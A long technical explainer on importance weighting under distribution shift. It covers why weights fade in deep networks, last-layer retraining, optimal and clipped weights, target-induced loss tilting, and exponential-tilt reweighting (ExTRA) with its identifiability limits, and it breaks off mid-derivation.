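Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relationship to that number. They took a majority vote of nine runs for each weighting, and on average 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on a test image. Runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time.

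The reason is easiest to see with a linear classifier that can separate the training classes perfectly. Let m_i be the distance of example i from the decision boundary, and let c be the overall size of the classifier's parameters. The usual logistic loss on a correctly classified example is roughly exp(−c m_i) once c m_i is large. With a weight, it becomes

w_i exp(−c m_i) = exp(−c [m_i − log(w_i)/c]).

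A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by log(256)/c, or about 5.5/c. When the data are separable, training can always reduce the loss further by increasing c, so this shift shrinks towards zero. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that the boundary converges to the one with the widest margin between the classes. That boundary depends only on the positions of the examples, so their weights don't affect it.

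If the classifier can't fit every training example, c stays finite and the weights keep their effect. But a large network usually can fit every example. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, so no sensible rule could fit them all. The network memorised the wrong labels, and the weights still had little effect.

The same explanation predicts that an L2 penalty, which penalises large parameters, should help because it keeps c finite. In the experiments it restored part of the weights' effect. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, doesn't limit c and made no difference. The L2 penalty is awkward to use because its size, as well as the weights, then determines the strength of the correction. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the effect, but Byrd and Lipton could not say why. Subsampling, which here means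 deleting training examples from one of the two classes, changed the predictions, and they suggest that it could perhaps replace weighting when the training set is large enough.

How much this matters depends on how long training lasts. Developers typically fine-tune BERT, a language model, for three or four passes over the training data. In a test on pairs of sentences, the predictions of the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 passes to settle, so weights can still have an effect in ordinary fine-tuning.

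Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal theory of the fading, based on the same tendency of training to produce wide margins. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, also from 2021, points out that the earlier failures all involved losses with exponential tails, like the logistic loss. The form of the tail matters because if the loss instead falls as a power of the margin, (c m_i)^(−a), the weighted loss is w_i c^(−a) m_i^(−a). The factor c^(−a) is the same for every example, so increasing c no longer makes the weights negligible.

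This fading is harmless when the weights are unnecessary, as they are for a flexible model under covariate shift with ample data. It is harmful in cases like the four-cell example, where the right prediction on grass differs between source and target. It affects only analysts who retrain with the weights, not those who apply them directly to a classifier's probabilities.

### Retraining only the last layer

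A common compromise is last-layer retraining, in which developers train a network normally, freeze everything except its final layer, and refit that layer on held-out data. The final layer is a linear classifier with far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it often cannot fit every example, and the importance weights still have some effect on the fitted classifier.

Earlier work had found that retraining a classifier's last layer on held-out data improved accuracy in the worst group, even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested why by varying the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately in the training and held-out sets. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training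 set, so the benefit comes mainly from the balance of the data rather than from retraining itself.

Hill and colleagues' results support applying a correction at the last layer. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces classified by hair colour, training the whole network with class weights gave very poor accuracy in the worst group. Retraining that network's last layer with balanced classes raised worst-group accuracy to match that of the best balanced network. They also checked how fast retrained layers approach the widest-margin boundary. The layers had not reached it after ten times the usual number of training steps, so the theoretical limit in which the effect of the weights vanishes may poorly describe last-layer retraining in practice.

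### The best weights for a finite sample

Exact importance weights make the weighted loss correct on average, but they also add variance, so they may not produce the best classifier. Holstege and colleagues work out this trade-off for a linear regression with two groups. The outcome is y = a_g + β·x + noise, where the intercept a_g depends on the group g, the slopes β for the d features are the same in both groups, and the noise has variance σ². The fitted model doesn't include the group, so it uses one intercept for both.

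Group 1 has share p_tr in the source and p_te in the target. The analyst weights the source so that group 1 has some share p, using weights p/p_tr for group 1 and (1 − p)/(1 − p_tr) for group 0. Exact importance weights correspond to p = p_te, and no weighting to p = p_tr. In a large sample, the expected squared error in the target is approximately σ² plus two terms:

Bias: [p_te(1 − p)² + (1 − p_te)p²] (a1 − a0)²

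Variance: σ² [p²/p_tr + (1 − p)²/(1 − p_tr)] (d + 1)/n.

The bracket in the variance term is the average squared weight, so this term equals σ²(d + 1)/n_eff. The bias is smallest at p = p_te, and the variance is smallest at p = p_tr. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero gives

(a1 − a0)²(p − p_te) + σ²(d + 1)(p − p_tr) / (n p_tr(1 − p_tr)) = 0,

and therefore

p* = (p_te + k p_tr)/(1 + k), where k = σ²(d + 1) / (n (a1 − a0)² p_tr(1 − p_tr)).

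The best share lies between the target share and the source share. It is closer to the source share when the data are noisy, there are many features, the sample is small or the groups are similar.

Suppose group 1 makes up 10% of the source and 50% of the target. With 500 examples, 50 features, and a noise variance and intercept gap both equal to 1, k = 51/45 ≈ 1.13 and p* ≈ 0.29.

| Share given to group 1 | Weights (group 1, group 0) | n_eff | Bias | Variance | Sum |
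|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (no weighting) | 1, 1 | 500 | 0.410 | 0.102 | 0.512 |
| 0.29 (best) | 2.88, 0.79 | 360 | 0.295 | 0.142 | 0.437 |
| 0.50 (exact weights) | 5, 0.56 | 180 | 0.250 | 0.283 | 0.533 |

In this case, using exact weights is slightly worse than using no weights. With 5,000 examples, the best share would be 0.46, close to the exact answer.

Most problems have no such formula, so Holstege and colleagues search for good weights numerically. They set aside part of the source as a validation set, fit the model with the current weights, and adjust the weights to reduce the validation loss. The validation loss uses the exact importance weights because it is meant to estimate the target loss. They tested this on last-layer retraining with three data sets: Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, which consists of pairs of sentences. The results below are for ordinary group weighting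 and are percentages averaged over five runs. Average accuracy gives each group equal weight.

| Data set | Average, exact weights | Average, optimised | Worst group, exact weights | Worst group, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.9 | 92.0 | 82.6 | 85.4 |
| CelebA | 90.5 | 90.7 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| MultiNLI | 84.0 | 84.3 | 72.1 | 76.1 |

They also applied the search to four other methods of handling groups, which gives 15 combinations of method and data set. The measure they were optimizing rose significantly in 12 of them at the 10% level and in 8 at the 5% level. But on CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by 3.7 points for a method that infers the groups from a first model's mistakes, and by 4.3 points for a method that discards examples from large groups, although in the second case they were optimizing average accuracy.

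The theory predicts larger gains from optimising when there is less data. On CelebA, the gain was largest with about a tenth of the images, but it was smaller with a twentieth, probably because the validation set had become too small to guide the search. The method also needs the target's group shares. If the target is unlabelled, an analyst has to estimate them, and wrong estimates would make the search optimise for the wrong target.

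A different goal can call for the opposite adjustment. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, looked for the weight that minimises the error rate of the worse-off class when retraining a last layer. The conventional choice is r, the size of the common class divided by that of the rare one. For bell-shaped features and a squared loss, they derived a larger optimum:

ρ = r + (r − 1) · δ/(2π − δ),

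where π is the share of the rare class and δ = d/n is the number of features per example. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there is one feature for every five examples, r = 4 but ρ = 7.

Their equations imply that overfitting weakens the effect of the weights, so with these numbers a weight of 7 balances the classes as a weight of 4 would with unlimited data. Large networks show a stronger form of this weakening. Once δ reaches 2π, no finite weight can equalise the two error rates. In tests with only 20 retraining images, the larger weight gave a more balanced classifier than the conventional weight did, both on CelebA and on a set of truck and plane pictures. Applying the formula takes some judgement, because Stromberg and colleagues counted only the two or three directions in which the network's features varied much, rather than all its features.

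The two results don't conflict because they have different objectives. Holstege and colleagues minimise the average loss over the target, and fitting the rare group less closely can reduce that loss by lowering variance. That trade-off isn't available when the goal is to equalise the errors of two classes. An analyst should therefore decide which kind of error matters before adjusting the weights.

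### Clipping, normalisation and relative weights

Simpler remedies change the weights by a fixed rule. Clipping replaces any weight above a limit with the limit. Relative weights replace w = q/p with q/(p + λq), which equals w/(1 + λw). This shrinks large weights smoothly, and the result never exceeds 1/λ. The table applies both methods to 500 source pictures from the four-cell example. The last column shows the average estimate of the background rule's error rate in the target, where the true rate is 80%. The estimates in every row are normalized by the sum of the weights.

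| Weights | Effective sample size | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 145 | 80% |
| Relative, λ = 0.1 | 170 | 74% |
| Clipped at 2 | 212 | 67% |
| Relative, λ = 0.5 | 250 | 60% |
| None | 500 | 20% |

Clipping the weights more tightly makes the estimate more precise but moves it back towards the source, though this can still be worthwhile. With weights clipped at 2, cows make up one third of the animals on grass in the reweighted source, compared with 0.8 in the source and one sixth in the target. A classifier fitted to these data would at least learn that camels are more common than cows on grass.

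Clipping helps most when the large weights are estimation errors. In a simulation with exact weights, Cortes and colleagues found that clipping made no difference until they clipped the largest 1%, and then performance got worse because the large weights were correct. They did better by sorting the weights into bands and giving every example the average weight of its band, choosing the number of bands by cross-validation on the training data. This approach ranges from exact weights, with one example in each band, to no weighting, with a single band.

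Self-normalisation means dividing by the sum of the weights, Σ w_i, instead of by n. With 500 source pictures, dividing by n gives the estimated error rate of the background rule a standard error of 7.4 percentage points. Dividing by the sum reduces this to 1.8 points, almost as low as with 500 labelled target pictures. When a sample happens to contain too many camels on grass, the weighted number of mistakes and the sum of the weights both rise, so most of the error cancels. Self-normalisation introduces a bias of about 0.1 points, which disappears as the sample grows.

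This estimate is far more precise than an effective sample size of 145 would imply. That figure is based on the assumption that mistakes are equally common in every group, but here the rule is always wrong in the two heavily weighted cells. The effective sample size is therefore a useful warning sign, but not an exact measure of precision for every question.

Normalisation does little for training, since dividing every weight by the same number doesn't change the best-fitting classifier unless the training objective includes a penalty. It also can't help when one example dominates. Cortes and colleagues describe a case in which the source and target are so far apart that nearly all the weights in a typical sample are negligible, and the largest normalised weight is larger than all the others combined.

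### Target-induced loss tilting

Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, propose a way to get the effect of relative weights without estimating any weights. Their method, target-induced loss tilting, fits two functions at once: a predictor f, which the analyst will use, and an auxiliary function b, which the analyst will discard. For n labelled source examples and m target inputs x′_j, it minimises

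(1/n) Σ (f(x_i) + b(x_i) − y_i)² + (λ/m) Σ b(x′_j)².

The first term fits the sum of the two functions to the source labels, and the second penalises b wherever target inputs occur. In regions that are common in the source but rare in the target, b can therefore correct the errors of f with little penalty, but f has to be accurate by itself where the target is common, because the penalty on b is large there.

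Write f\*(x) for the average label at x, which for a binary label is the source posterior η(x). With unlimited data, the best b for a given f is

b(x) = −[p(x)/(p(x) + λq(x))] (f(x) − f\*(x)).

The factor in square brackets always lies between 0 and 1, and b shrinks as f improves. Substituting this b back into the objective shows that f minimises

E_P[ (q(x)/(p(x) + λq(x))) (f(x) − f\*(x))² ].

These are exactly the relative weights, although the analyst never computes them. A small λ brings the criterion closer to the target error but increases the variance, and a very large λ gives the ordinary source fit.

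Yamamoto and Wainwright tested TILT on a regression problem with 4,096 features and 1,024 labelled source examples, using a network for f that was too small to represent the true relation. At the largest shift, the means of the two populations were 3 standard deviations apart, which makes E_P[w²] = exp(9) ≈ 8,100. All 1,024 source examples would be worth about an eighth of one example, and exact importance weighting deteriorated rapidly as the shift grew. TILT was the most stable of the methods they compared. On photographs made darker and blurrier in the target, two versions of TILT beat training on the source alone once the shift was moderate, but one of them was slightly worse when there was no shift.

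In both tests, the researchers chose λ using labelled target examples, which an analyst with an unlabelled target doesn't have. The photograph results varied little over a broad middle range of λ, so a rough choice may be good enough. The finite-sample guarantees cover only regression with a squared loss.

The boundedness of b also has a drawback. Where the target is common and the source is rare, p/(p + λq) is close to 0, so mistakes there have little effect on the criterion. The method is stable in such regions because it no longer requires f to be accurate in them. With no overlap, every f would score equally well.

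TILT also assumes covariate shift, so in the four-cell example it would still estimate the source probabilities, which are wrong for the target. Despite its name, TILT is not an exponential tilt, which models how the density itself changes between source and target.

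## What does an exponential tilt assume, and how is it fitted?

The weights of 5, 0.25, 0.25 and 3 in the four-cell example depend on the background and the animal together. An exponential tilt allows such weights, but only through a limited number of unknown coefficients:

log w(x,k) = θ_k·T(x) + α_k.

Here k is the class, and T(x) is a list of p numbers, called tilt features, computed from the input. Each class has its own intercept α_k and p coefficients θ_k, so K classes give K(p + 1) unknowns. If a feature has a coefficient of 0.7 for cows, each extra unit of that feature roughly doubles the weight of a cow picture. The source densities can have any shape, because the model restricts only how the target densities differ from them.

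### Origins in case-control studies

Statisticians developed this kind of model, usually called a density ratio model, for case-control studies, in which researchers recruit fixed numbers of sick and healthy people and compare their characteristics. Suppose that logistic regression describes the disease in the whole population,

P(Y=1 | x) = exp(a + b·x) / (1 + exp(a + b·x)),

and that a share π of the population is sick. By Bayes' rule, the density of x is P(Y=1 | x)p(x)/π among the sick and P(Y=0 | x)p(x)/(1 − π) among the healthy. Dividing the first by the second removes p(x):

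p(x | Y=1) / p(x | Y=0) = exp(b·x + a + log((1 − π)/π)).

Fokianos and Kaimi (2006) introduce the model with this derivation in *On the effect of misspecifying the density ratio model*. The derivation shows that logistic regression and an exponential tilt between the two classes are the same assumption, and that recruiting extra patients changes only the intercept. If 1% of the population but half of the study is sick, the intercept of a logistic regression rises by log 99 ≈ 4.6, while b stays the same.

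Prentice and Pyke proved in 1979 that researchers can ignore the recruitment scheme and still estimate b consistently by ordinary logistic regression, as *Inference for case-control studies with incident and prevalent cases* (2018) recounts. Qin's 1998 paper, *Inferences for case-control and semiparametric two-sample density ratio models*, started from the density ratio and estimated its coefficients without assuming a shape for the density among healthy people.

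Anderson had already applied the idea to unlabelled data in 1979. The method uses a sample from each class and a third, unlabelled sample with unknown class proportions. It estimates those proportions and can use the unlabelled points to update the classifier. Zhang and Tan (2019), in *Semi-supervised Logistic Learning Based on Exponential Tilt Mixture Models*, built a regularised version for labelled and unlabelled samples with different class proportions, assuming label shift between the two.

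In all of this work, the tilt relates one class to another. Maity and colleagues instead relate each class in the source to the same class in the target, with a separate tilt for each class. Fitting these tilts is harder than fitting one in a case-control study, where researchers have a sample from each of the two densities they compare. Here the target is unlabelled, so they have only a sample from the mixture of all its classes.

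### Which shifts the model can describe

If every θ_k is 0, the weight is exp(α_k), a single number for each class. This is label shift, with exp(α_k) = q(k)/p(k).

If the intercepts and coefficients are the same for every class, the weight no longer depends on the label. This is a special case of covariate shift, because the log of the input ratio q(x)/p(x) has to be linear in T(x). Suppose a single input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the source and 0.8 in the target. The log ratio is then about 0.22 − 0.28x², which a tilt can represent with T(x) = (x, x²) but not with T(x) = x. Maity and colleagues' description of their model as an extension of covariate shift is therefore true only when the tilt features are rich enough.

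The model also limits how the target relation can differ from the source posterior. By the definition of the weight,

Q(Y=k | x) = w(x,k) P(Y=k | x) p(x)/q(x).

Dividing this expression for k = 1 by the one for k = 0 removes p(x)/q(x). Taking logs gives

log-odds in target = log-odds in source + (α_1 − α_0) + (θ_1 − θ_0)·T(x).

The change in log-odds must therefore be linear in the tilt features. In the four-cell example, a tilt can represent the opposite changes on grass and sand if its features include the background.

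*Estimation with missing not at random binary outcomes via exponential tilts* (Maity, 2025) treats the target labels as missing data and compares the exponential tilt with a model that Kim and Yu proposed in 2011. In Kim and Yu's model, the log weight is g(x) + γy plus a constant, where g can be any function. Their model covers every covariate shift, but it changes the log-odds by the same amount γ at every input, so it can't describe the four cells. The exponential tilt puts more restrictions on how the input distribution can change, but it lets the change in log-odds vary with the input.

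Tilted empirical risk minimisation, the subject of *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021), exponentiates each example's loss to change how much influence large losses have. Despite the similar name, it does not model a difference between populations.

### Choosing the tilt features

Maity and colleagues say that T should identify the subpopulations that the source and target share. If source and target examples with the same class and the same value of T have the same distribution, the right coefficients can reweight the source perfectly. But this also depends on how T codes the groups. If T is a single number equal to 0, 1 or 2 for three groups, the log weight must change by equal steps, so the model can't give the middle group five times the weight of either of the other two. Using a separate indicator feature for each group removes this restriction.

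Often nobody has recorded the groups. Maity and colleagues suggest either learning T with a neural network at the same time as the coefficients or using features from an existing network, as they did in their image experiments. A longer list of features is more likely to distinguish the relevant groups, but it adds coefficients to estimate and more ways to match the target inputs incorrectly.

A simulation in their appendix shows this second drawback. Each class is a round cloud of points in the plane. In the source, class 1 is centred on (−δ, −2) and class 0 on (δ, 2). In the target, the centres are (δ, −2) and (−δ, 2). The vertical coordinate predicts the class in the same way in both populations, but the horizontal coordinate's relationship to the class reverses, much as the background's does in the cows and camels example. If the class proportions stay the same, log w is 2δx₁ for class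 1 and −2δx₁ for class 0, so the horizontal coordinate x₁ is the only tilt feature needed.

With T(x) = x₁, reweighting gave the most accurate classifier at both small and large values of δ. With both coordinates as tilt features, it beat the unweighted classifier only when δ was small. Maity and colleagues attribute the failure at large δ to a lack of identification. Including the vertical coordinate allows a wrong solution in which each cloud moves vertically instead of horizontally, producing the same target inputs with the labels swapped.

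Leaving out the right feature can also make a test less likely to detect a difference between distributions. Fokianos and Kaimi drew 100 observations from each of two skewed distributions whose correct feature was log x. A standard test detected the difference in 95% of simulations when it used log x, but in only 76% when it used x. Because they had samples from both distributions, they could also estimate a suitable transformation from the data. An analyst with an unlabelled target can compare features only by how well they reproduce the target inputs, and the simulation with the two clouds shows that a wrong tilt can reproduce them perfectly.

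### ExTRA, step by step

Maity and colleagues call their fitting method Exponential Tilt Reweighting Alignment, or ExTRA. It begins with the density of the target inputs. Multiplying each source class density by its weight and adding up the classes gives

q(x) = Σ_k p(x,k) exp(θ_k·T(x) + α_k).

The analyst has a sample from the left-hand side and labelled data about each p(x,k), so the task is to find coefficients that make the two sides agree. Write q_θ(x) for the right-hand side at some trial coefficients. ExTRA measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

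E_Q[log q(X) − log q_θ(X)],

which is zero when the two densities are the same and positive otherwise.

Calculating this directly would require the density of images within each class, which is very hard to estimate. A classifier avoids the problem. Write η_k(x) for the source probability of class k given x, so that p(x,k) = p(x)η_k(x). Then

log q_θ(x) = log p(x) + log Σ_k η_k(x) exp(θ_k·T(x) + α_k).

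Neither log q(x) nor log p(x) depends on the coefficients, so minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the average of the last term over the target inputs. Computing that term requires only the class probabilities from a source classifier.

The coefficients also need a constraint. Without one, adding 1 to every α_k would always raise this average by 1. But q_θ has to be a probability density, which means that the weights must average 1 over the source:

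N(θ,α) = E_P[exp(θ_Y·T(X) + α_Y)] = 1.

ExTRA builds the constraint into the objective by subtracting log N:

L(θ,α) = E_Q[log Σ_k η_k(X) exp(θ_k·T(X) + α_k)] − log N(θ,α).

Adding a constant to every α_k now changes both terms of L by the same amount, so L stays the same. After maximising L, the analyst subtracts log N from every α_k so the weights average 1. Each source example x with known label y then receives the weight exp(θ_y·T(x) + α_y).

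With every θ_k set to 0, L is the same likelihood that expectation-maximisation maximises. In the hospital example from the discussion of label shift, L is then 0 at the source prevalence of 20%, 0.074 at 33%, 0.105 at the true target prevalence of 50%, and 0.095 at 60%. Choi (2026) explains in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* that L equals the divergence between the target and source inputs minus the divergence that remains after tilting, so L cannot exceed the original divergence. The original divergence in the hospital example is 0.105, so the tilt to 50% prevalence accounts for the whole difference between the two sets of inputs.

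### Practical details of the fit

The objective for a general tilt, unlike the label-shift likelihood, may have several local maxima, and Choi warns that a search may converge without finding the global maximum. Maity and colleagues ran ExTRA from ten different starting points on each Waterbirds target. Fitting took about 12 seconds for 100 passes through the Waterbirds data.

They process the data in small batches and can add a penalty λ(N + 1/N), which is smallest when N = 1, to keep the normaliser N close to 1 when the source and target overlap little. They set λ to zero for Waterbirds, where overlap was good, and to 10⁻⁶ for a second image benchmark, where it was poor. Choi instead uses an L2 penalty on all the coefficients.

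For Waterbirds, Maity and colleagues chose the learning rate, the number of passes and the method of calibrating the source classifier by taking the combination with the best value of the objective, L. This needs no target labels, but it is a risky way to choose the calibration. The best value of L is 0.159 for the overconfident version of the hospital classifier, whose scores are all 0% or 100%, and only 0.105 for the correct probabilities. The rule would therefore pick the overconfident classifier, even though the resulting prevalence estimate is wrong.

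The limit of 0.105 no longer applies because N uses the true source labels while the rest of L uses the classifier's wrong probabilities. Maity computes N from the classifier's probabilities instead, so the limit applies to both classifiers. The objective then no longer favours the overconfident classifier, but it doesn't reveal the error either, so checking calibration on labelled source data is safer.

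### How fast the estimates converge

Maity and colleagues prove that the average absolute error of the weights, E_P|ŵ − w|, is with high probability at most a constant times

r √(log n_Q) + √((p + 1)K/n_P) + √((p + 1)K/n_Q).

n_P and n_Q are the numbers of source and target examples, and r is the rate at which the error in the source classifier's log-probabilities shrinks as n_P grows. The same bound applies to the coefficients. Quadrupling both samples halves the last two terms, but the first term dominates if the classifier learns slowly. For Waterbirds, with 512 features, two classes and 4,795 source images, the second term is √(1,026/4,795) ≈ 0.46, before multiplying by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The theorem therefore shows that the method works with enough data, but doesn't guarantee much precision at this sample size.

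If the weights are off by 0.1 on average, an accuracy estimate based on them is off by at most 10 percentage points, apart from sampling error.

The theorem assumes that the inputs are bounded, that the classifier converges to the true source probabilities, and that the objective curves downwards around the true coefficients. Write ξ for the full list of coefficients and ξ\* for the true list. The third assumption requires some μ > 0 such that, for every ξ,

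L(ξ) ≤ L(ξ\*) − (μ/2) ‖ξ − ξ\*‖².

This assumes that the true coefficients fit the target inputs better than any others do, and therefore that the tilt is identifiable. Maity and colleagues discuss identification separately, and show that the tilt is identifiable if every class has an anchor set and the tilt features vary enough within those sets.

As written, the curvature assumption can never hold, because adding a constant c to every α_k moves ξ a distance of c√K away from ξ\* but leaves L unchanged. It can hold only if the normalisation is fixed, for example by considering only coefficients whose weights average 1. The appendix states that many unnormalised sets of coefficients give the same objective, but the assumption doesn't exclude them.

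Even then, the inequality can hold only near the true parameter ξ\*. With bounded features, L falls at most in proportion to the distance from ξ\*, while the right-hand side falls with the square of the distance. It would be reasonable to assume the inequality only near ξ\*, but that wouldn't rule out a second, equally good maximum far away, such as one with the labels swapped.

### Results on Waterbirds

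Maity and colleagues presented ExTRA at ICLR in 2023. Their Waterbirds experiments used features from ResNet18, a small image network introduced in 2016, so the accuracies below reflect the image models of that time. The classifiers and the tilt used the same 512 features, and ExTRA was not given the background labels.

The researchers built five targets from the test and validation images. One contained all four groups, and each of the others contained one group of landbirds and one of waterbirds. In those four, the correct weight for the two missing groups is zero, which an exponential can approach but never reach.

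The most difficult target contained only landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. These two groups make up 240 of the 4,795 source images, or 5%. The 10% of source images with the largest ExTRA weights, about 480 images, included slightly over 80% of these 240, while random weights would include 10%. Even so, only about 40% of the top-weighted images came from these two groups. Of the 16 images with the largest weights, 12 did. Some of the mistakes were understandable. For example, one of the other four images showed a landbird on land against a blue sky that resembled water.

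Maity and colleagues then fitted logistic regressions to the weighted source images. Overall, these were more accurate than three methods that also had no group labels, and about as accurate as three methods that had them. The first three methods didn't use the target inputs, so the advantage over them reflects the value of those inputs as well as the tilt. ExTRA did less well when both kinds of bird appeared on water, but so did a classifier fitted only to the source images from those two groups.

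In another test, the researchers fitted 120 logistic regressions with different weightings and penalties, and used three criteria to choose a model for each target. ExTRA used weighted accuracy on held-out source images, and source validation used unweighted accuracy on the same kind of images. The third criterion, ATC-NE, scored each model by its confidence on the target inputs, using a threshold set on source data. The table shows the target accuracy of each chosen model, and the rank correlation between each criterion's scores and the true target accuracies of all 120 models. A rank correlation of 1 means that the criterion put the models in the right order, and a negative value means that it tended to reverse the order.

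| Target | Accuracy: ExTRA | Accuracy: source validation | Accuracy: ATC-NE | Rank correlation: ExTRA | Rank correlation: source validation | Rank correlation: ATC-NE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both birds on land | 0.819 | 0.854 | 0.871 | 0.419 | 0.807 | 0.760 |
| Landbirds on water, waterbirds on land | 0.741 | 0.616 | 0.646 | 0.747 | −0.519 | −0.590 |
| Landbirds on land, waterbirds on water | 0.978 | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.906 |
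| Both birds on water | 0.757 | 0.737 | 0.747 | 0.361 | −0.318 | −0.411 |
| All four groups | 0.856 | 0.803 | 0.818 | 0.658 | 0.263 | 0.178 |

ExTRA chose the most accurate model for three targets and tied with source validation for a fourth. It did worse than both alternatives on the target containing landbirds and waterbirds on land. Landbirds on land make up most of that target and 73% of the source, so unweighted source accuracy was already a good guide to target accuracy, and estimating weights added error. ExTRA helped most when the target contained only the two rare groups, for which source validation ranked the models in roughly the reverse of the correct order.

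The paper also reports average rank correlations of 0.753, 0.166 and 0.110, but its own rows average 0.63, 0.24 and 0.17, though the order of the three methods is the same. ExTRA's results also varied between starting points. For the target with all four groups, its rank correlation of 0.658 had a standard deviation of 0.295, so a single run could have been much less informative.

Maity later returned to the target with all four groups, again without using the backgrounds. A logistic regression fitted to the source classified 79.5% of target images correctly, and one fitted to target labels classified 92.6% correctly. Maity reports that classifiers fitted using the tilt came close to 92.6%. The features therefore contained enough information to recover most of the lost accuracy without target labels.

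### Results on BREEDS

Waterbirds has only two classes, and its source includes every group in the target. BREEDS, a benchmark that Santurkar and colleagues built from ImageNet photographs in 2020, is more demanding. The version that Maity and colleagues used has 30 broad classes, and the source and target contain different subgroups of each. For example, the "fruit" class consists of strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples in the source, and buckeyes, corn, ears and acorns in the target.

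The original benchmark therefore has no overlap between the groups. Maity and colleagues created overlap by adding a small fraction of labelled target images to the source, and they varied this fraction from zero upwards. ExTRA's input did not identify the added images. The tilt used 2,048 features per image from SwAV, a 2020 network trained on unlabelled images. With 30 classes, this gives 61,470 coefficients, compared with 1,026 for Waterbirds.

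Maity and colleagues compared a classifier fitted with ExTRA weights to classifiers fitted to the unweighted source or only to the added target images. As the fraction grew, the unweighted classifier improved very slowly because the added images remained a small part of its data. The classifier fitted only to the added images improved faster but never outperformed ExTRA, even though fitting it required knowing which images came from the target. ExTRA could also learn from source images that resembled the target. Its largest weights were less concentrated on the added images than they had been on the right groups in Waterbirds. The researchers think this is because many of the original source images were useful too.

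ExTRA also beat the unweighted classifier when the source contained no images from the target groups. The theory doesn't explain this result, because reweighting images of strawberries and pineapples can't produce images of acorns. A plausible explanation is that some source images share visual features with the target groups, so giving them more weight makes the classifier rely on features that are useful for both.

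## When do unlabelled inputs fail to determine the tilt?

ExTRA fits tilt coefficients that reproduce the distribution of the target inputs. Two sets of coefficients can both reproduce it exactly but imply opposite labels, and more unlabelled data can't show which set is right. Maity and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled inputs generally don't determine the coefficients without a further assumption about the classes and the tilt features.

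### One equation for all the weights

Everything the analyst can learn about the weights comes from one equation. Since q(x,k) = w(x,k)p(x,k), adding over the classes and dividing by p(x) gives

q(x)/p(x) = Σ_k w(x,k) η_k(x),

where η_k(x) is the source probability of class k. For a binary label this is

q(x)/p(x) = w(x,1) η(x) + w(x,0) (1 − η(x)).

The two sets of inputs determine the left-hand side and the source labels determine η(x), which leaves the weights as the unknowns. Tasche (2022) derives this equation for every kind of shift with overlap in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*. Finding weights that satisfy it perfectly is therefore no evidence that the tilt model is true.

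In the four-cell example, grass is 1.2 times as common in the target as in the source, and 80% of source pictures with grass show cows. The equation for grass is

1.2 = 0.8 w(grass, cow) + 0.2 w(grass, camel).

The true weights, 0.25 for cows and 5 for camels, satisfy this equation, but so do other pairs. Weights of 1.2 and 1.2 are the covariate-shift answer, and weights of 1.5 and 0 would mean that every target picture with grass shows a cow. Each new input adds one equation but two more unknown weights. A tilt helps because a few coefficients determine the weights at every input, so the equations at different inputs all constrain the same coefficients. Whether they are enough to determine those coefficients depends on the tilt features and the source distribution.

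### Label switching

Maity and colleagues show with normal distributions that the constraint can be too loose. Take two equally common classes and a single input x with standard deviation 1 in each class. In the source, class 0 has mean −1 and class 1 has mean +1. In the target, one class has mean 0 and the other has mean 3. If a class moves from mean m to mean m′ and keeps its share, its log weight is

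(m′ − m)x − (m′² − m²)/2,

which is a tilt with T(x) = x. The target inputs form one cluster around 0 and another around 3, and there are two ways to match the classes to the clusters.

| | Straight tilt | Crossed tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 moves | from −1 to 0 | from −1 to 3 |
| Class 1 moves | from 1 to 3 | from 1 to 0 |
| log w(x,0) | x + 0.5 | 4x − 4 |
| log w(x,1) | 2x − 4 | −x + 0.5 |
| w(3,0) | 33.1 | 2,981 |
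| w(3,1) | 7.39 | 0.082 |
| q(3)/p(3) | 7.45 | 7.45 |
| Probability of class 1 at x = 3 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Both tilts give the same density of target inputs at every x, not only at 3, so unlabelled inputs can't distinguish between them. Statisticians call this problem label switching when it arises in clustering, where an algorithm can find two clusters but can't determine which name belongs to which. A single labelled target example near x = 3 would favour the correct tilt by about 90 to 1.

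Maity and colleagues state the example for classes of any size but swap only the means, which reproduces the inputs only when the classes are equally common. Otherwise the class proportions must be swapped too, which requires correcting the intercepts. Suppose class 1 makes up 30% of both populations. The crossed tilt then has to make class 1 the larger cluster, so its intercept rises by log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 and the intercept of class 0 falls by the same amount. The inputs therefore cannot even determine whether the prevalence of class 1 is 30% or 70%.

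### The twin solution

Normal distributions make the ambiguity easy to see, but it doesn't depend on them. For a binary label, take any pair of weights that satisfies the equation and define a twin:

w′(x,1) = w(x,0) (1 − η(x))/η(x)

w′(x,0) = w(x,1) η(x)/(1 − η(x)).

Substituting the twin into the equation only swaps the two terms on the right-hand side, so the input ratio stays the same. The target probability of class 1 is the class 1 term divided by the sum of the two, so the twin changes Q(Y=1 | x) to 1 − Q(Y=1 | x) at every input. The construction requires only that η(x) is never 0 or 1.

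An assumption about the shift can identify the target relation only if it excludes the twin. Covariate shift requires equal weights for the two classes at each input, which the twin violates unless η(x) is always 0.5. Label shift requires a constant weight for each class, which the twin violates unless η(x) is the same everywhere, meaning the inputs don't help predict the label.

For an exponential tilt, write ℓ(x) for the source log-odds of class 1. The twin's log weights are

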